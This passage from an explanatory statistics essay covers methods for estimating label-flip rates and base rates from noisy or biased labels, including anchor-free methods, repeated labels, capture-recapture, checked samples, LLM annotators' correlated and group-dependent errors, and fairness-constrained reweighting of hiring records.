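The weaker condition comes at a price. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, explain that under irreducibility alone the estimate can converge to the truth arbitrarily slowly, whereas actual anchors guarantee a rate of roughly 1/√n. They also give the size of the error when irreducibility fails:

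estimated base rate = true base rate + (1 − true base rate) × hidden share,

where the hidden share is the largest proportion of the negatives that could pass for a random sample of positives. In the failure above, the true base rate was 20% and the estimate 25%, so the hidden share was 6.25%. In Yao and colleagues' own example, a true proportion of 0.5 comes out as 0.7.

Yao and colleagues try to reduce this error by moving a small set of cases from the negatives to the positives, which creates an artificial anchor set. Their method gives about 0.5 in the example. But the two samples would have been the same if the true proportion had been 0.7, and a method that uses only those samples would still give about 0.5. Their method can therefore improve the estimate when irreducibility fails only by risking an error when irreducibility holds. Yao and colleagues describe irreducibility as hard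 to check, since nobody has a sample of the true negatives.

Zhu and colleagues use outside knowledge instead. One of their examples is marketing, where no amount of demographic information makes a purchase certain. If an expert can say how likely the surest case is, the analyst can divide the ceiling by that probability. In the failure above, knowing that the surest patient has a 0.8 chance of disease gives 0.60 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, so ρ₊ is correctly estimated as 0.25. An upper limit also helps. If the expert can say only that no patient's chance is above 0.9, the estimate becomes 0.33, which is still too high but closer than 0.40. Zhu and colleagues prove that a valid upper limit never lowers the estimate below the true value.

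### More than two labels: the smallest matrix that encloses the data

With three or more labels, the data can identify the matrix even if no case is certain. Li and colleagues use a geometric method to do this. With three labels, each person's observed-label probabilities are three numbers that add up to 1, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Under class-dependent corruption, every such point lies inside a smaller triangle. Each corner of the smaller triangle gives the observed-label probabilities for someone certain to belong to one of the classes, so finding the corners is the same as finding the matrix.

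If the data contain anchors, some points sit on the triangle's corners. If not, many triangles enclose all the points, and Li and colleagues choose the one with the smallest area. They train a neural network to predict the true-label probabilities and multiply its output by an adjustable matrix. The training penalises both a poor fit to the records and a matrix whose triangle is large.

They prove that the smallest triangle is the right one if the true-label probabilities are "sufficiently scattered". With three labels, the possible true-label probabilities form a triangle. The cases must completely surround the largest circle that fits inside this triangle, and no rotated copy of the triangle may contain them all. The circle touches each side at its midpoint, where one label is impossible and the other two are equally likely. So every pair of labels needs cases on both sides of that midpoint,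 with the third label ruled out. Cases split 70/30 and 30/70 between each pair are enough, so no label has to be more than 70% likely in any case.

This does not help with two labels. The triangle shrinks to a line segment and the circle fills it, so surrounding the circle requires a case at each end, an anchor for each label. Li and colleagues therefore claim that their condition is weaker than the anchor-point assumption only for more than two labels.

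The size of a two-by-two noise transition matrix is its determinant, 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, so the smallest matrix that fits is the one with the highest flip rates. With binary labels, the method would therefore give the same answer as the standard algorithm. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* chooses the explanation that makes people's true-label probabilities differ as much as possible, and with two labels this also selects the highest flip rates. It assumes that anchors exist but does not have to locate them. In the failure above, both this method and the smallest-matrix method would return 0.40.

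Li and colleagues' experiments used an earlier generation of methods. On images with 100 classes and 45% of labels flipped, the error in their estimated matrix was about 0.25, compared with about 0.75 for the methods that preceded theirs. They said that estimating the observed-label probabilities was the remaining bottleneck.

### Reading the rate from a group instead of a point

Garg and colleagues avoid that bottleneck in the one-sided case. They rank people by a classifier's score and use only those above a threshold, the "top bin". If this bin contains 6% of the population and 20% of the recorded positives, and everyone in it is truly positive, the base rate is 6 ÷ 20 = 30%. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because the method uses them only to form the bin. Any negatives in the bin bias the estimate upwards, and a small bin makes it unstable.

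De Juan and colleagues extended this idea to the whole matrix in 2026, for flips in any direction and any number of labels. For each label, their method considers groups that contain at least a set share, γ, of all cases and finds the one where that label is most common. The mix of labels in that group then gives the probabilities for the corresponding true label. With two labels, the share of positive records estimates 1 − ρ₊ in the group for the positive label and ρ₋ in the group for the negative label. The paper calls this one-sided selective classification because it selects cases for one label at a time, which is unrelated to one-sided flips.

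If 98% of the selected group is ill in the clinic with ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.1, then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 59% of the group will have a diagnosis, and the estimated missed-positive rate will be 0.41 instead of 0.4. The error of 0.01 is the slope, 0.5, times the 2% of the group who are healthy.

#### The error bound

De Juan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error for any entry of the matrix is at most

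C × (R + ε) + √(2 ln(K ÷ δ) ÷ a).

Here K is the number of labels and a is the number of selected cases, drawn from data that played no part in choosing the group. The first part of the formula is the bias and the second is the variance:

- R is the lowest share of wrong cases that any group of the required size could have, judged by the true labels.
- ε is the additional share of wrong records in the group because the selection was imperfect.
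- C measures how badly the corruption blurs the labels. With two labels it is 2 ÷ (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), or 4 for the clinic.

With two labels and δ = 0.05, the variance part is 0.086 for 1,000 selected cases and 0.027 for 10,000. The formula does not depend on the number of features. But the standard algorithm's bound includes the error of a probability estimate at a single point, and with many features that error shrinks very slowly as the sample grows.

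A smaller γ makes the group purer but leaves fewer cases in it. If R shrinks in proportion to γ, the error falls roughly as n^(−1/3) with the best choice of γ, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

Without anchors, R does not shrink to zero, however small the group. In the failure above, where ρ₊ = 0.25 and the surest positive has a 0.8 probability of being positive, even the best group is 20% healthy. The method would still estimate ρ₊ at about 0.40, an error of 0.15, while the bias part of the bound would allow an error of up to 0.53. De Juan and colleagues say the method remains effective as long as R is small. The analyst cannot check from the records whether R is small, because computing R requires the true labels.

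#### The two algorithms

Both algorithms split the data in half, learn from one half, and choose the group and read off the rates in the other.

The first one trains a classifier to separate one label from the rest and sorts the second half by the classifier's score. It then considers groups of the top-scoring cases, increasing in size from a set minimum, and keeps the group in which the label makes up the largest share. The classifier has to rank cases correctly but doesn't have to estimate their probabilities accurately, and ranking is easier for common methods such as boosted trees.

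The second algorithm trains a classifier that accepts or rejects each case. The penalty is 1 for accepting a case without the target label and c, a number between 0 and 1, for rejecting any case. The ideal classifier accepts a case only if its chance of carrying the label is at least 1 − c. The algorithm tries a range of values for c and keeps the one that gives the purest sufficiently large group of accepted cases. The classifier only has to put cases on the right side of the cutoff, so it doesn't need to rank the cases it accepts.

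The variance term in the first algorithm's error guarantee contains a factor of 1,000 under the square root, and with 10,000 selected cases it exceeds 1. Since no flip rate can be wrong by more than 1, this guarantee shows how the error shrinks but gives no usable margin of error. For the second algorithm, with two labels and 20 values of c, the same term is about 0.037. Both bounds also divide the classifier's excess error by γ, so if the group is 0.5% of the data, that error is multiplied by 200.

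De Juan and colleagues also describe how to choose the size of the group. As it grows, the share of cases with the label first fluctuates, then settles on a plateau close to the true rate, and finally drops when cases from other classes enter. They recommend the largest group on the plateau. But a plateau does not show that the group contains anchors, because the share will also settle, at the wrong level, if many patients have the same top probability of 0.8.

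#### The experiments

In the main experiments, de Juan and colleagues corrupted the labels of two standard collections that had clean labels. Letter has 20,000 examples of the 26 letters, each described by 16 features, and they replaced half of its labels with other letters at random. MNIST has 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and they changed 20% of its labels to a neighbouring digit. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

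On both collections, the errors of the new algorithms kept falling as the sample grew, while the error of the standard anchor method levelled off. The new algorithms' errors fell along a similar trend to that of an "oracle", an estimator that started from the true matrix and used image features learned from clean labels.

Further experiments on the full collections give the average error per entry of the matrix. Satellite is a smaller collection of 6,435 examples in six classes.

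| Data and classifier | Share of labels flipped | Anchor method | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, random forest | 20%, to any other label | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| MNIST, neural network | 20%, to any other label | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Letter, random forest | 45%, to one other label | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| MNIST, neural network | 45%, to one other label | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
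| Satellite, random forest | 45%, to one other label | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

An average error of 0.044 per entry is large because each true letter has 26 entries. The errors add up to about 1.1 per letter, so the estimated probability that a letter is recorded correctly could be off by as much as 0.57. The new algorithms reduce the average error by a factor of seven to nine.

Part of that gain may come from de Juan and colleagues' choice of the 97th percentile for the anchor method. Each letter makes up only about 4% of the collection, so the case at the 97th percentile is one of the less typical examples of its letter. On MNIST, where each digit makes up about 10%, the anchor method did much better, and with 45% of labels flipped it beat the first algorithm. It also narrowly beat both algorithms on Satellite at that noise level.

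The new algorithms' advantage is clearer with many features. On 5,000 images, the anchor method's error rose as the number of features increased from 100 to 1,000, while the new algorithms' errors barely changed.

All of these experiments used class-dependent corruption and images that people can usually identify with confidence, so they tested estimation where anchors are plentiful. All had more than two labels. De Juan and colleagues warn that their method may struggle when one class is much rarer than the others. Their main experiments required each group to contain at least 0.5% of the data, so if 1% of patients had a condition, a pure group would have to contain at least half of all the true cases and nobody else.

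## Extra labels: repeated judgements and checked samples

An analyst who has no cases with near-certain labels can collect auxiliary labels, which are further labels for the same cases, such as a second doctor's diagnosis or an expert's review of the file.

### Three labels for the same case

Liu and colleagues prove that three labels, but not two, are enough to identify the noise transition matrix for a single case. A case is one combination of features, so the result covers corruption that depends on the features. With only one label, the matrix is almost entirely undetermined, as in the example with an observed-label probability of 0.7.

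The labels must be independent once the true label and the features are fixed. For example, if a patient is ill, one doctor's miss must not make another doctor's miss more likely. The labels must also have the same flip rates and be informative, which with two classes means that ρ₊ and ρ₋ do not add up to 1.

The result follows from counting the unknowns and the observable numbers. The three unknowns are ρ₊, ρ₋ and the true-label probability p, and each additional label adds one observable number.

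| Number of labels | Chance that all of them are positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | p(1 − ρ₊) + (1 − p)ρ₋ |
| 2 | p(1 − ρ₊)² + (1 − p)ρ₋² |
| 3 | p(1 − ρ₊)³ + (1 − p)ρ₋³ |

Two labels supply only the first two rows, because the chances of two negatives or of a disagreement follow from these. Liu and colleagues give two explanations that two labels cannot separate. In the first, p is 0.7 and both flip rates are 0.2. In the second, p is 0.8, ρ₊ is 0.242 and ρ₋ is 0.07. Under both, a label is positive 62% of the time and two labels are both positive 46% of the time. A third label separates them, because all three labels are positive 36.1% of the time under the first explanation and 34.8% under the second.

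To solve for the unknowns, call the three shares q₁, q₂ and q₃.

1. Compute s = (q₃ − q₁q₂) ÷ (q₂ − q₁²). This is the sum of 1 − ρ₊ and ρ₋.
2. Compute t = s × q₁ − q₂. This is their product.
3. Find the two numbers with that sum and product.

For the first explanation, s is 1 and t is 0.16, so the two numbers are 0.8 and 0.2. If ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1, the larger number is 1 − ρ₊ and the smaller is ρ₋, so ρ₊ and ρ₋ are both 0.2. Without that assumption, the solution with positives and negatives swapped would also fit, as it does with a single label.

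The divisor in step 1 is zero when p is 0 or 1, so the repeated-label method needs cases whose true label is uncertain, unlike the anchor method, which needs cases where it is certain.

The shares also describe a population, so they can't be estimated from three votes on one patient. The analyst needs many patients with the same features, or a group in which everyone has the same flip rates. In the second case, p is the group's base rate.

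The labellers' error rates need not be equal. If each of three labellers has their own ρ₊ and ρ₋, there are seven unknowns. Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible combinations, whose shares give seven independent numbers. Joseph Kruskal's older theorem, on which Liu and colleagues build, also covers this case. With only two such labellers, there would be five unknowns and three numbers.

### Two labels when flips are one-sided

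If ρ₋ is zero, one unknown disappears and two labels suffice. Anyone with a first positive label is then a true positive, and the second label tests how often the labeller detects one:

**P(second label positive | first label positive) = 1 − ρ₊**

If 15% of a group are positive on the first label and 7.5% are positive on both, then half of the people with a positive first label also have a positive second one, so ρ₊ is 0.5 and the base rate is 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30%. If 11.25% were positive on both, ρ₊ would be 0.25 and the base rate 20%. With one label per person, the base rate in group B of the earlier two-group example could be anything from 15% to 30%, and a second label would narrow that range to a single value.

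Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and take the share of marked fish in a second catch as the share of the population that they caught the first time. Epidemiologists apply it to lists of patients. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version with a small correction for chance:

estimated cases = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (cases on both + 1) − 1.

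With 10,000 people, 1,500 on each list and 750 on both, the estimate is 2,999 cases, plus or minus about 107. The lists can have different miss rates, because the share of people on one list who also appear on the second measures the second list's detection rate, and vice versa.

The calculation is sensitive to false positive labels. Suppose the true base rate is 20%, ρ₊ is 0.45 and ρ₋ is 0.05. Each label is then positive for 15% of people, and both are positive for 6.25%. An analyst who assumed one-sided flips would estimate ρ₊ at 0.58 and the base rate at 36%, almost twice the true rate. Two labels nearly always fit some one-sided explanation, so the analyst could not detect the error from them.

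A third label makes it possible to test whether flips are one-sided and ρ₊ is constant. If both assumptions hold, a third positive should be as common among people whose first two labels are positive as a second positive is among people whose first label is positive. In this example the shares are 53% and 42%, so at least one assumption fails. The test does not show which, because the gap could come from flips in the other direction or from differences in ρ₊ between people.

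### Borrowing labels from near neighbours

Most datasets have only one label per person. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, take the missing labels from similar cases. They assume that each case and its two nearest neighbours share a true label, count how often the three recorded labels agree, and solve the three-label equations. The method doesn't require cases whose true label is certain (anchors), or knowing which label the neighbours share. Because every case contributes, the error falls with the square root of the whole sample size, not just the number of anchors.

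They tested the assumption on two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Similarity depends on the features a neural network has learned, so they trained networks on labels with different amounts of feature-dependent corruption. The table shows how often an image and its two neighbours had the same true label.

| Labels used to learn the features | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
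|---|---|---|
| All correct | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 20% wrong | 88–89% | 83–84% |
| 40% wrong | 78–80% | 65–68% |

The first row is nearly circular because those networks had learned the true labels of the images they were grouping. The other rows are more relevant to an analyst with biased records.

Neighbours with different true labels bias the estimate. Suppose flips are one-sided, ρ₊ is 0.5, the base rate is 30%, and only 80% of a true positive's neighbours are also truly positive. A neighbour of someone recorded as positive is then also recorded as positive 40% of the time, so the estimates are 0.6 for ρ₊ and 37.5% for the base rate.

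Better features make the estimated matrix considerably more accurate. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 30% of labels flipped, the average error per entry was 0.145 with features from a network trained on partly corrupted labels and 0.037 with features learned from the images alone.

This assumption is stronger than it looks, because if people with identical features always share a true label, the features determine that label and every case is an anchor point. Liu and colleagues concede that the requirement seems strange at first, but justify it with a model in which very similar cases receive a single true label together. That is reasonable for two nearly identical photographs of a cat. But if defendants with a certain file have a 40% chance of reoffending, the nearest neighbour of one who reoffends will also reoffend only about 40% of the time.

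Features can also serve directly as extra labels. Liu and colleagues prove that one recorded label and two informative features identify a two-class matrix within a group that shares that matrix, if all three are independent given the true label. A blood test and a scan that respond to different effects of a disease might qualify.

### When labellers share a prejudice

All of these methods treat agreement between labels as a sign of accuracy. Labellers who share a prejudice agree because they miss the same people, so the methods underestimate ρ₊.

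Suppose that 30% of applicants are truly qualified, and half of them have unconventional careers. Labellers miss 80% of the qualified applicants with unconventional careers and 20% of the other qualified applicants, so ρ₊ is 0.5 overall and 15% of applicants get a positive label. With two labels per applicant, both are positive for 10.2% of applicants. The one-sided calculation estimates 1 − ρ₊ as 10.2 ÷ 15 = 0.68, so the estimated ρ₊ is 0.32 and the estimated base rate is 22%. In general, the calculation overestimates 1 − ρ₊ by the variance of the detection rate among true positives, divided by the average detection rate.

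Adding a third label makes the estimates worse. All three labels would be positive for 7.8% of applicants, and the three-label equations would give ρ₊ = 0.23, ρ₋ = 0.02 and a base rate of 17%. These equations have an exact solution, so the fit would show no sign of a problem. If every labeller always missed the unconventional half and always recognised the rest, the labels would agree perfectly, the estimated ρ₊ would be zero and the estimated base rate would be 15%.

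The error comes from pooling applicants with different miss rates. If the analyst knows which applicants have unconventional careers, estimating ρ₊ separately for them gives the correct 0.8, because labels are independent within that set. The same applies to prejudice against a protected group if the dataset records group membership and labellers recognise at least some of the group's true positives. Error remains when labellers react to something the dataset leaves out.

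Medical researchers have long faced this problem, because they often estimate the accuracy of several tests without a definitive one. They call the three-label approach a latent class model. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests may be dependent because they measure the same substance in the blood or all work less well in mild cases. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that researchers often cannot tell whether such dependence exists.

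Three tests give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which leaves none for checking the model. A fourth test gives fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, so a model can include some dependence between tests. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) evaluated models of this kind on data simulated with dependence patterns from four real datasets.

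Patient lists have the same weakness. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports that hospital practitioners code the diagnoses in one French database and are often also responsible for reporting cases to the others. A patient on one list is therefore more likely to be on another, which makes the estimated number of cases too low. The review recommends using at least three sources but found only one study that used three. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* found that all its sources depended on one another and had to model the dependence between each pair.

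### AI models as labellers

AI models make extra labels cheap, but they tend to make errors on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine models together are therefore worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

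Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each labeller's error rates from patterns of agreement. The panel's accuracy was 72%, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Neither Dawid and Skene's method nor weighting the votes by accuracy closed more than 11% of that gap on any dataset.

The models dated from 2024 and 2025, but stronger models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the two made errors on the same items. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, so the three-label equations would overestimate their accuracy.

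Some labelling errors depend on group membership. Törnberg (2026, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*) gave 19 models pairs of texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. All 19 were less likely to label the second version professional, by 77 percentage points on average, and 18 were more likely to label it toxic. A second model would therefore tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. The same bias produces missed positives for "professional" and false positives for "toxic", so the direction of the flips depends on the question.

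Names had much smaller effects, and not all of them disadvantaged minorities. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected for the visible name bias while leaving the dialect bias in place.

Wang and Song (2026) tested four models on hate speech in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, using 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups. All four scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements, but two missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The two models tended to describe the statements about women as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that names sex as a protected characteristic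 did not close the gap.

Here a second model's labels could help, because one of the other models missed almost no positives for women. But all four models made the same error in 26 cases, about 9.5 times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. Of these, 24 were false positives, in which the models labelled abuse of individuals or unprotected targets as hate speech. One-sided flips would be a poor assumption for these labels.

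Other studies do not find a uniform pattern:

- For comments about Black people, *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that more capable models were generally slower to see hatefulness than expected, whereas the least capable were quicker.
- *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared AI labels with the judgements of human raters from different groups. The error was roughly the same for every group on two of three datasets. On the third it was 0.38 for Black raters and 0.23 to 0.30 for the others.
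- In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), AI labellers of Bengali social media posts missed on average 37 of the 46 posts that human annotators had marked as hateful.

The accuracy of simpler automatic labellers can also differ by group. Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, wrote labelling rules for a census dataset and found one that was 90–100% accurate in one group and 60–70% accurate in the other. They prove that such a rule can be no better than guessing for one group even if the true labels are perfectly fair. Their correction begins by estimating each rule's accuracy in each group from the rules' outputs alone.

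### Checking a sample

A checked sample avoids the independence problem because an expert establishes the true label for some cases. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook (2021) note in *Fairness On The Ground* that researchers often acknowledge label bias but rarely measure it. Their method for comparing how strictly human labellers treat different groups needs a source of ground truth.

If flips are one-sided, only observed negatives need checking. For example, if 15% of a group have a positive label and 30% are truly positive, then 15 ÷ 85 = 17.6% of the 85% with a negative label are missed positives. Checking 200 randomly chosen negative labels should therefore find about 35 missed positives.

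The 95% margin on that share is about 5.3 points either way, so it lies between 12.4% and 22.9%. Multiplying by 0.85 gives missed positives of 10.5% to 19.5% of the group. Adding the recorded 15% gives a base rate between 25.5% and 34.5%, and dividing the missed positives by the base rate gives ρ₊ between about 0.41 and 0.57. Halving the width of these ranges takes about 800 checks. If a second group of the same kind also had 200 checks, the difference between the two estimates of ρ₊ would have a margin of about 0.11, so smaller differences in how labellers treat the groups could go unnoticed.

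Assuming one-sided flips saves only about 30 checks in a random sample of 200 people from the whole group, because about 170 of them would have negative labels and still need checking. An analyst who doubts the assumption can test it with little extra work by checking some of the positives.

The rate of missed cases is much harder to estimate for rare conditions. If 1% of people have a positive label and 2% are truly positive, checking 200 people with negative labels would find two missed cases on average. There is a 13% chance of finding none, and that result would suggest that the labeller never misses anyone.

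*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows that checking only the positive labels can miss most of the errors. A small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Its false-positive rate was below 1%, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The flips were therefore nearly one-sided, and a check of the postings it had marked as remote would have found almost no errors.

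The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long postings were for better-paid jobs. Among otherwise comparable remote jobs, those it missed paid about 8% more than those it caught. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small, and labelling more postings would not have helped. A second pass by the same model would probably miss the same postings and make the labels look accurate. Random checks of the negatives would still give the correct average ρ₊, but not the rate for each kind of posting.

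Farahat recommends dividing the records into strata and checking both positives and negatives in each, with more checks where missed positives are likely. Two readers should follow a written rule without seeing the outcome under study. In the LinkedIn data, a reader's judgements varied with pay about three times as steeply when the reader could see the salary as when it was hidden, though Farahat calls the difference suggestive, not conclusive. A few checks also carry a lot of weight, since one reading in the largest stratum can stand for 300 records.

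Mistakes by the checker can bias the estimate. In the example with 200 checks, an expert who overlooked a fifth of the missed positives would put ρ₊ at about 0.44 instead of 0.5, and reading more files would not correct the error. Farahat's first benchmark, a field filled in by employers, was unreliable. Of the postings that the model seemed to have wrongly marked as remote, 86% were remote according to their text.

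An expert can check whether a job posting offers remote work by reading it. When the true label can't be determined from the file, as with an applicant's merit or a defendant's offences, an expert who rereads the file only adds another opinion.

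## Hiring records with one group's positives flipped: fairness constraints and reweighting

Hiring records contain a manager's judgement of an applicant's merit, with no later record to check it against. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) contrasts them with loan records, where the label is whether the borrower repaid on time. A firm never sees a rejected applicant do the job, so it doesn't learn which rejections were mistakes. For this reason, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, count flipped labels on qualified members of a disadvantaged group among the hardest biases to correct.

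Blum and Stangl compare the disadvantaged group with another group whose records they assume to be correct, so they need neither anchor points nor extra labels.

### The model

Group A is advantaged, and group B, the disadvantaged group, makes up a share r of the data. The 2019 model assumes the following:

- Group A's labels are all correct.
- In group B, the labeller flips each true positive to negative with the same probability, ρ₊, and never flips a true negative.
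- The two groups have the same base rate.
- The best possible classifier is wrong about the same share of people, η, in both groups, and its errors fall evenly across all kinds of people. This share is the irreducible error, because the features don't hold the information needed to avoid it.

Suppose that 30% of applicants in each group are truly qualified and that η is 0.1. Then a quarter of the applicants in each group look strong and have a 90% chance of being qualified, and the rest have a 10% chance. The labeller wrongly records half of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified.

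| Applicants | Share of group | Truly qualified | Positive records, group A | Positive records, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong-looking | 25% | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Others | 75% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 30% | 15% |

The features that mark a strong applicant may differ between the groups. If they were the same, an analyst could train on group A's records alone.

The best classifier accepts the strong-looking applicants and rejects the others. A classifier trained on the records without correction learns this rule for group A but rejects everyone in group B, because even the strong-looking applicants there have less than a 50% chance of a positive record. With η at 0.1, this happens when ρ₊ exceeds 0.44.

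### Reading the flip rate from the gap

Because group A's records are correct, its recorded rate of 30% is its base rate. By assumption, group B has the same base rate, so its recorded rate of 15% must equal (1 − ρ₊) × 30%, which gives ρ₊ = 0.5.

This estimate is correct only if the two groups have equal base rates. If group B's true rate is 20%, the labeller misses a quarter of its qualified applicants, so ρ₊ is 0.25, but the comparison still gives 0.5. Every corrected probability in group B is then 1.5 times its correct value.

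Blum and Stangl admit that the assumption may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend it with the example of offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The assumption is harder to defend in hiring because people choose where to apply, so two equally able populations can produce applicant pools with different shares of qualified people.

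The comparison also requires knowing which group's records are wrong. Liao and Naghizadeh also consider the opposite error, in which a decision-maker labels unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified. Recorded rates of 30% and 15% would fit a true rate of 15% in both groups and a false-positive label rate (ρ₋) of 0.176 in group A. To rule this out, an analyst would need to know either the lowest of group A's observed-label probabilities or how the records were labelled.

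### Reweighting

With an estimate of the gap, the analyst can give group B's positive records more weight in training. Blum and Stangl choose the weight that makes the ratio of positive to negative records the same in both groups:

weight = (0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) = 2.43.

For strong-looking applicants in group B, the ratio of positive to negative records rises from 45:55 to about 2:1, so the classifier accepts them. For the other applicants in group B, it rises from 5:95 to about 1:8, so the classifier still rejects them. In this example, any weight between 1.22 and 19 gives the same decisions, so a moderately wrong estimate of ρ₊ doesn't change them.

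That tolerance comes from the wide gap between 10% and 90% in the model. In the weighted records, the strong-looking applicants have a 67% chance of being qualified, when the truth is 90%. If true probabilities took every value between 0 and 1, the reweighted classifier would accept group B applicants only if their true probability was at least 58%. This is much better than the unweighted classifier, which would accept nobody, but it still wrongly rejects everyone between 50% and 58%. A weight of 3 would put the cutoff at exactly 50%.

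Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting recovers the best classifier from flipped labels. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) show that a very similar method, reweighing, exactly undoes selection bias, in which some people are missing from the data. They report that it fails on flipped labels, however. Part of the explanation for these seemingly conflicting findings is that missing positives change the odds of a positive record by the same factor for everyone in the group, which a weight can reverse, while flips scale down the probability, which a single weight can reverse only approximately. In Favier and colleagues' simulations, reweighing also did worse than expected on selection bias. They suspect the random-forest classifier they used but have no firm explanation.

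Reweighting can fail completely when group B suffers from both biases. In a counterexample from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group is qualified, the features reveal exactly who, and the labeller flips half of group B's positives. Two-thirds of group B's unqualified people are also missing from the data. For a group of 1,200, the records change as follows:

| Group B | Everyone | In the data | Recorded as positive |
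|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Unqualified | 900 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 600 | 150 |

The recorded rate is 150 out of 600 (25%), the same as in group A. The comparison therefore gives a flip rate of zero and a weight of 1, although the labeller missed half of the qualified people. Positive and negative records are equally common among the qualified, so accepting them and rejecting the whole group produce the same error on the recorded labels. If the flip rate were slightly higher, the classifier would reject the whole group.

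Blum and Stangl warn that the right weights depend on the exact form of the bias. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) requires the analyst to write that form down as a Bayesian network, a diagram of the variables with a probability for each link. Others can then inspect the assumption, but it may still be wrong.

### Training under equal opportunity

The main theorem in Blum and Stangl does not require an estimate of the flip rate. It uses a fairness constraint called equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of positives in each group. By the theorem, with enough data, the most accurate classifier that meets this constraint on the biased records is also the best classifier on the true labels.

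The first of the proof's two parts shows that the best classifier meets the constraint even on the biased records. In the hiring example, it accepts 75% of qualified applicants in each group (22.5 of every 30). It also accepts 75% of group B's recorded positives (11.25 of every 15), because they are a random sample of group B's qualified applicants.

The second part shows that no other classifier that meets the constraint is more accurate on the biased records. Rejecting everyone in group B no longer gives the highest accuracy on those records, because the constraint would then force the classifier to reject everyone in group A, whose labels are correct. More generally, Blum and Stangl show that the most accurate candidate on the biased records is always the best classifier, one that rejects everybody or one that accepts everybody. The theorem's two inequalities rule out the last two.

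Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of group B's true positives and true negatives that make it into the data. The best classifier beats rejecting everybody if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ρ₊) − ηβ₋] > 0,

and it beats accepting everybody if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ρ₊)] > 0.

The two conditions require most records to be positive among the people the best classifier accepts, and most to be negative among the people it rejects, with both groups counted together.

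If nobody is missing from the data, flips can only add negative records, so the best classifier always beats accepting everybody. The condition for beating the reject-everybody rule becomes

(1 − η)(1 − r × ρ₊) > ½.

With η = 0.1 and ρ₊ = 0.5, this holds unless group B makes up more than 89% of the data. If group B is at most a third of the data and η is below 0.25, the theorem holds for any flip rate below 1 and any amount of missing data in group B. The analyst can check whether η is below 0.25 using group A, because its records are correct and the best classifier's error rate there is η.

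The result is a classifier, not an estimate of ρ₊, so an auditor who wants to know how many qualified people the labeller missed still has to compare the groups' recorded rates.

The method doesn't need an estimate of the flip rate, but it does need the two groups to have equal base rates. If only 20% of group B is qualified and η stays at 0.1, the best classifier accepts 56% of qualified applicants in group B and 75% in group A. This violates equal opportunity even on perfect labels, so training under that constraint must produce a different classifier.

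### Other fairness constraints

Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and also requires the classifier to accept the same share of negatives in each group. With flipped labels, this second requirement rules out the best classifier. In the hiring example, the best classifier accepts 3.6% of recorded negatives in group A but 16.2% in group B, where many recorded negatives are qualified people whom the labeller missed. Equalized odds counts accepting them as false positives. If positives are missing from the data rather than mislabelled, all recorded negatives are true negatives, and Blum and Stangl prove that equalized odds works under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

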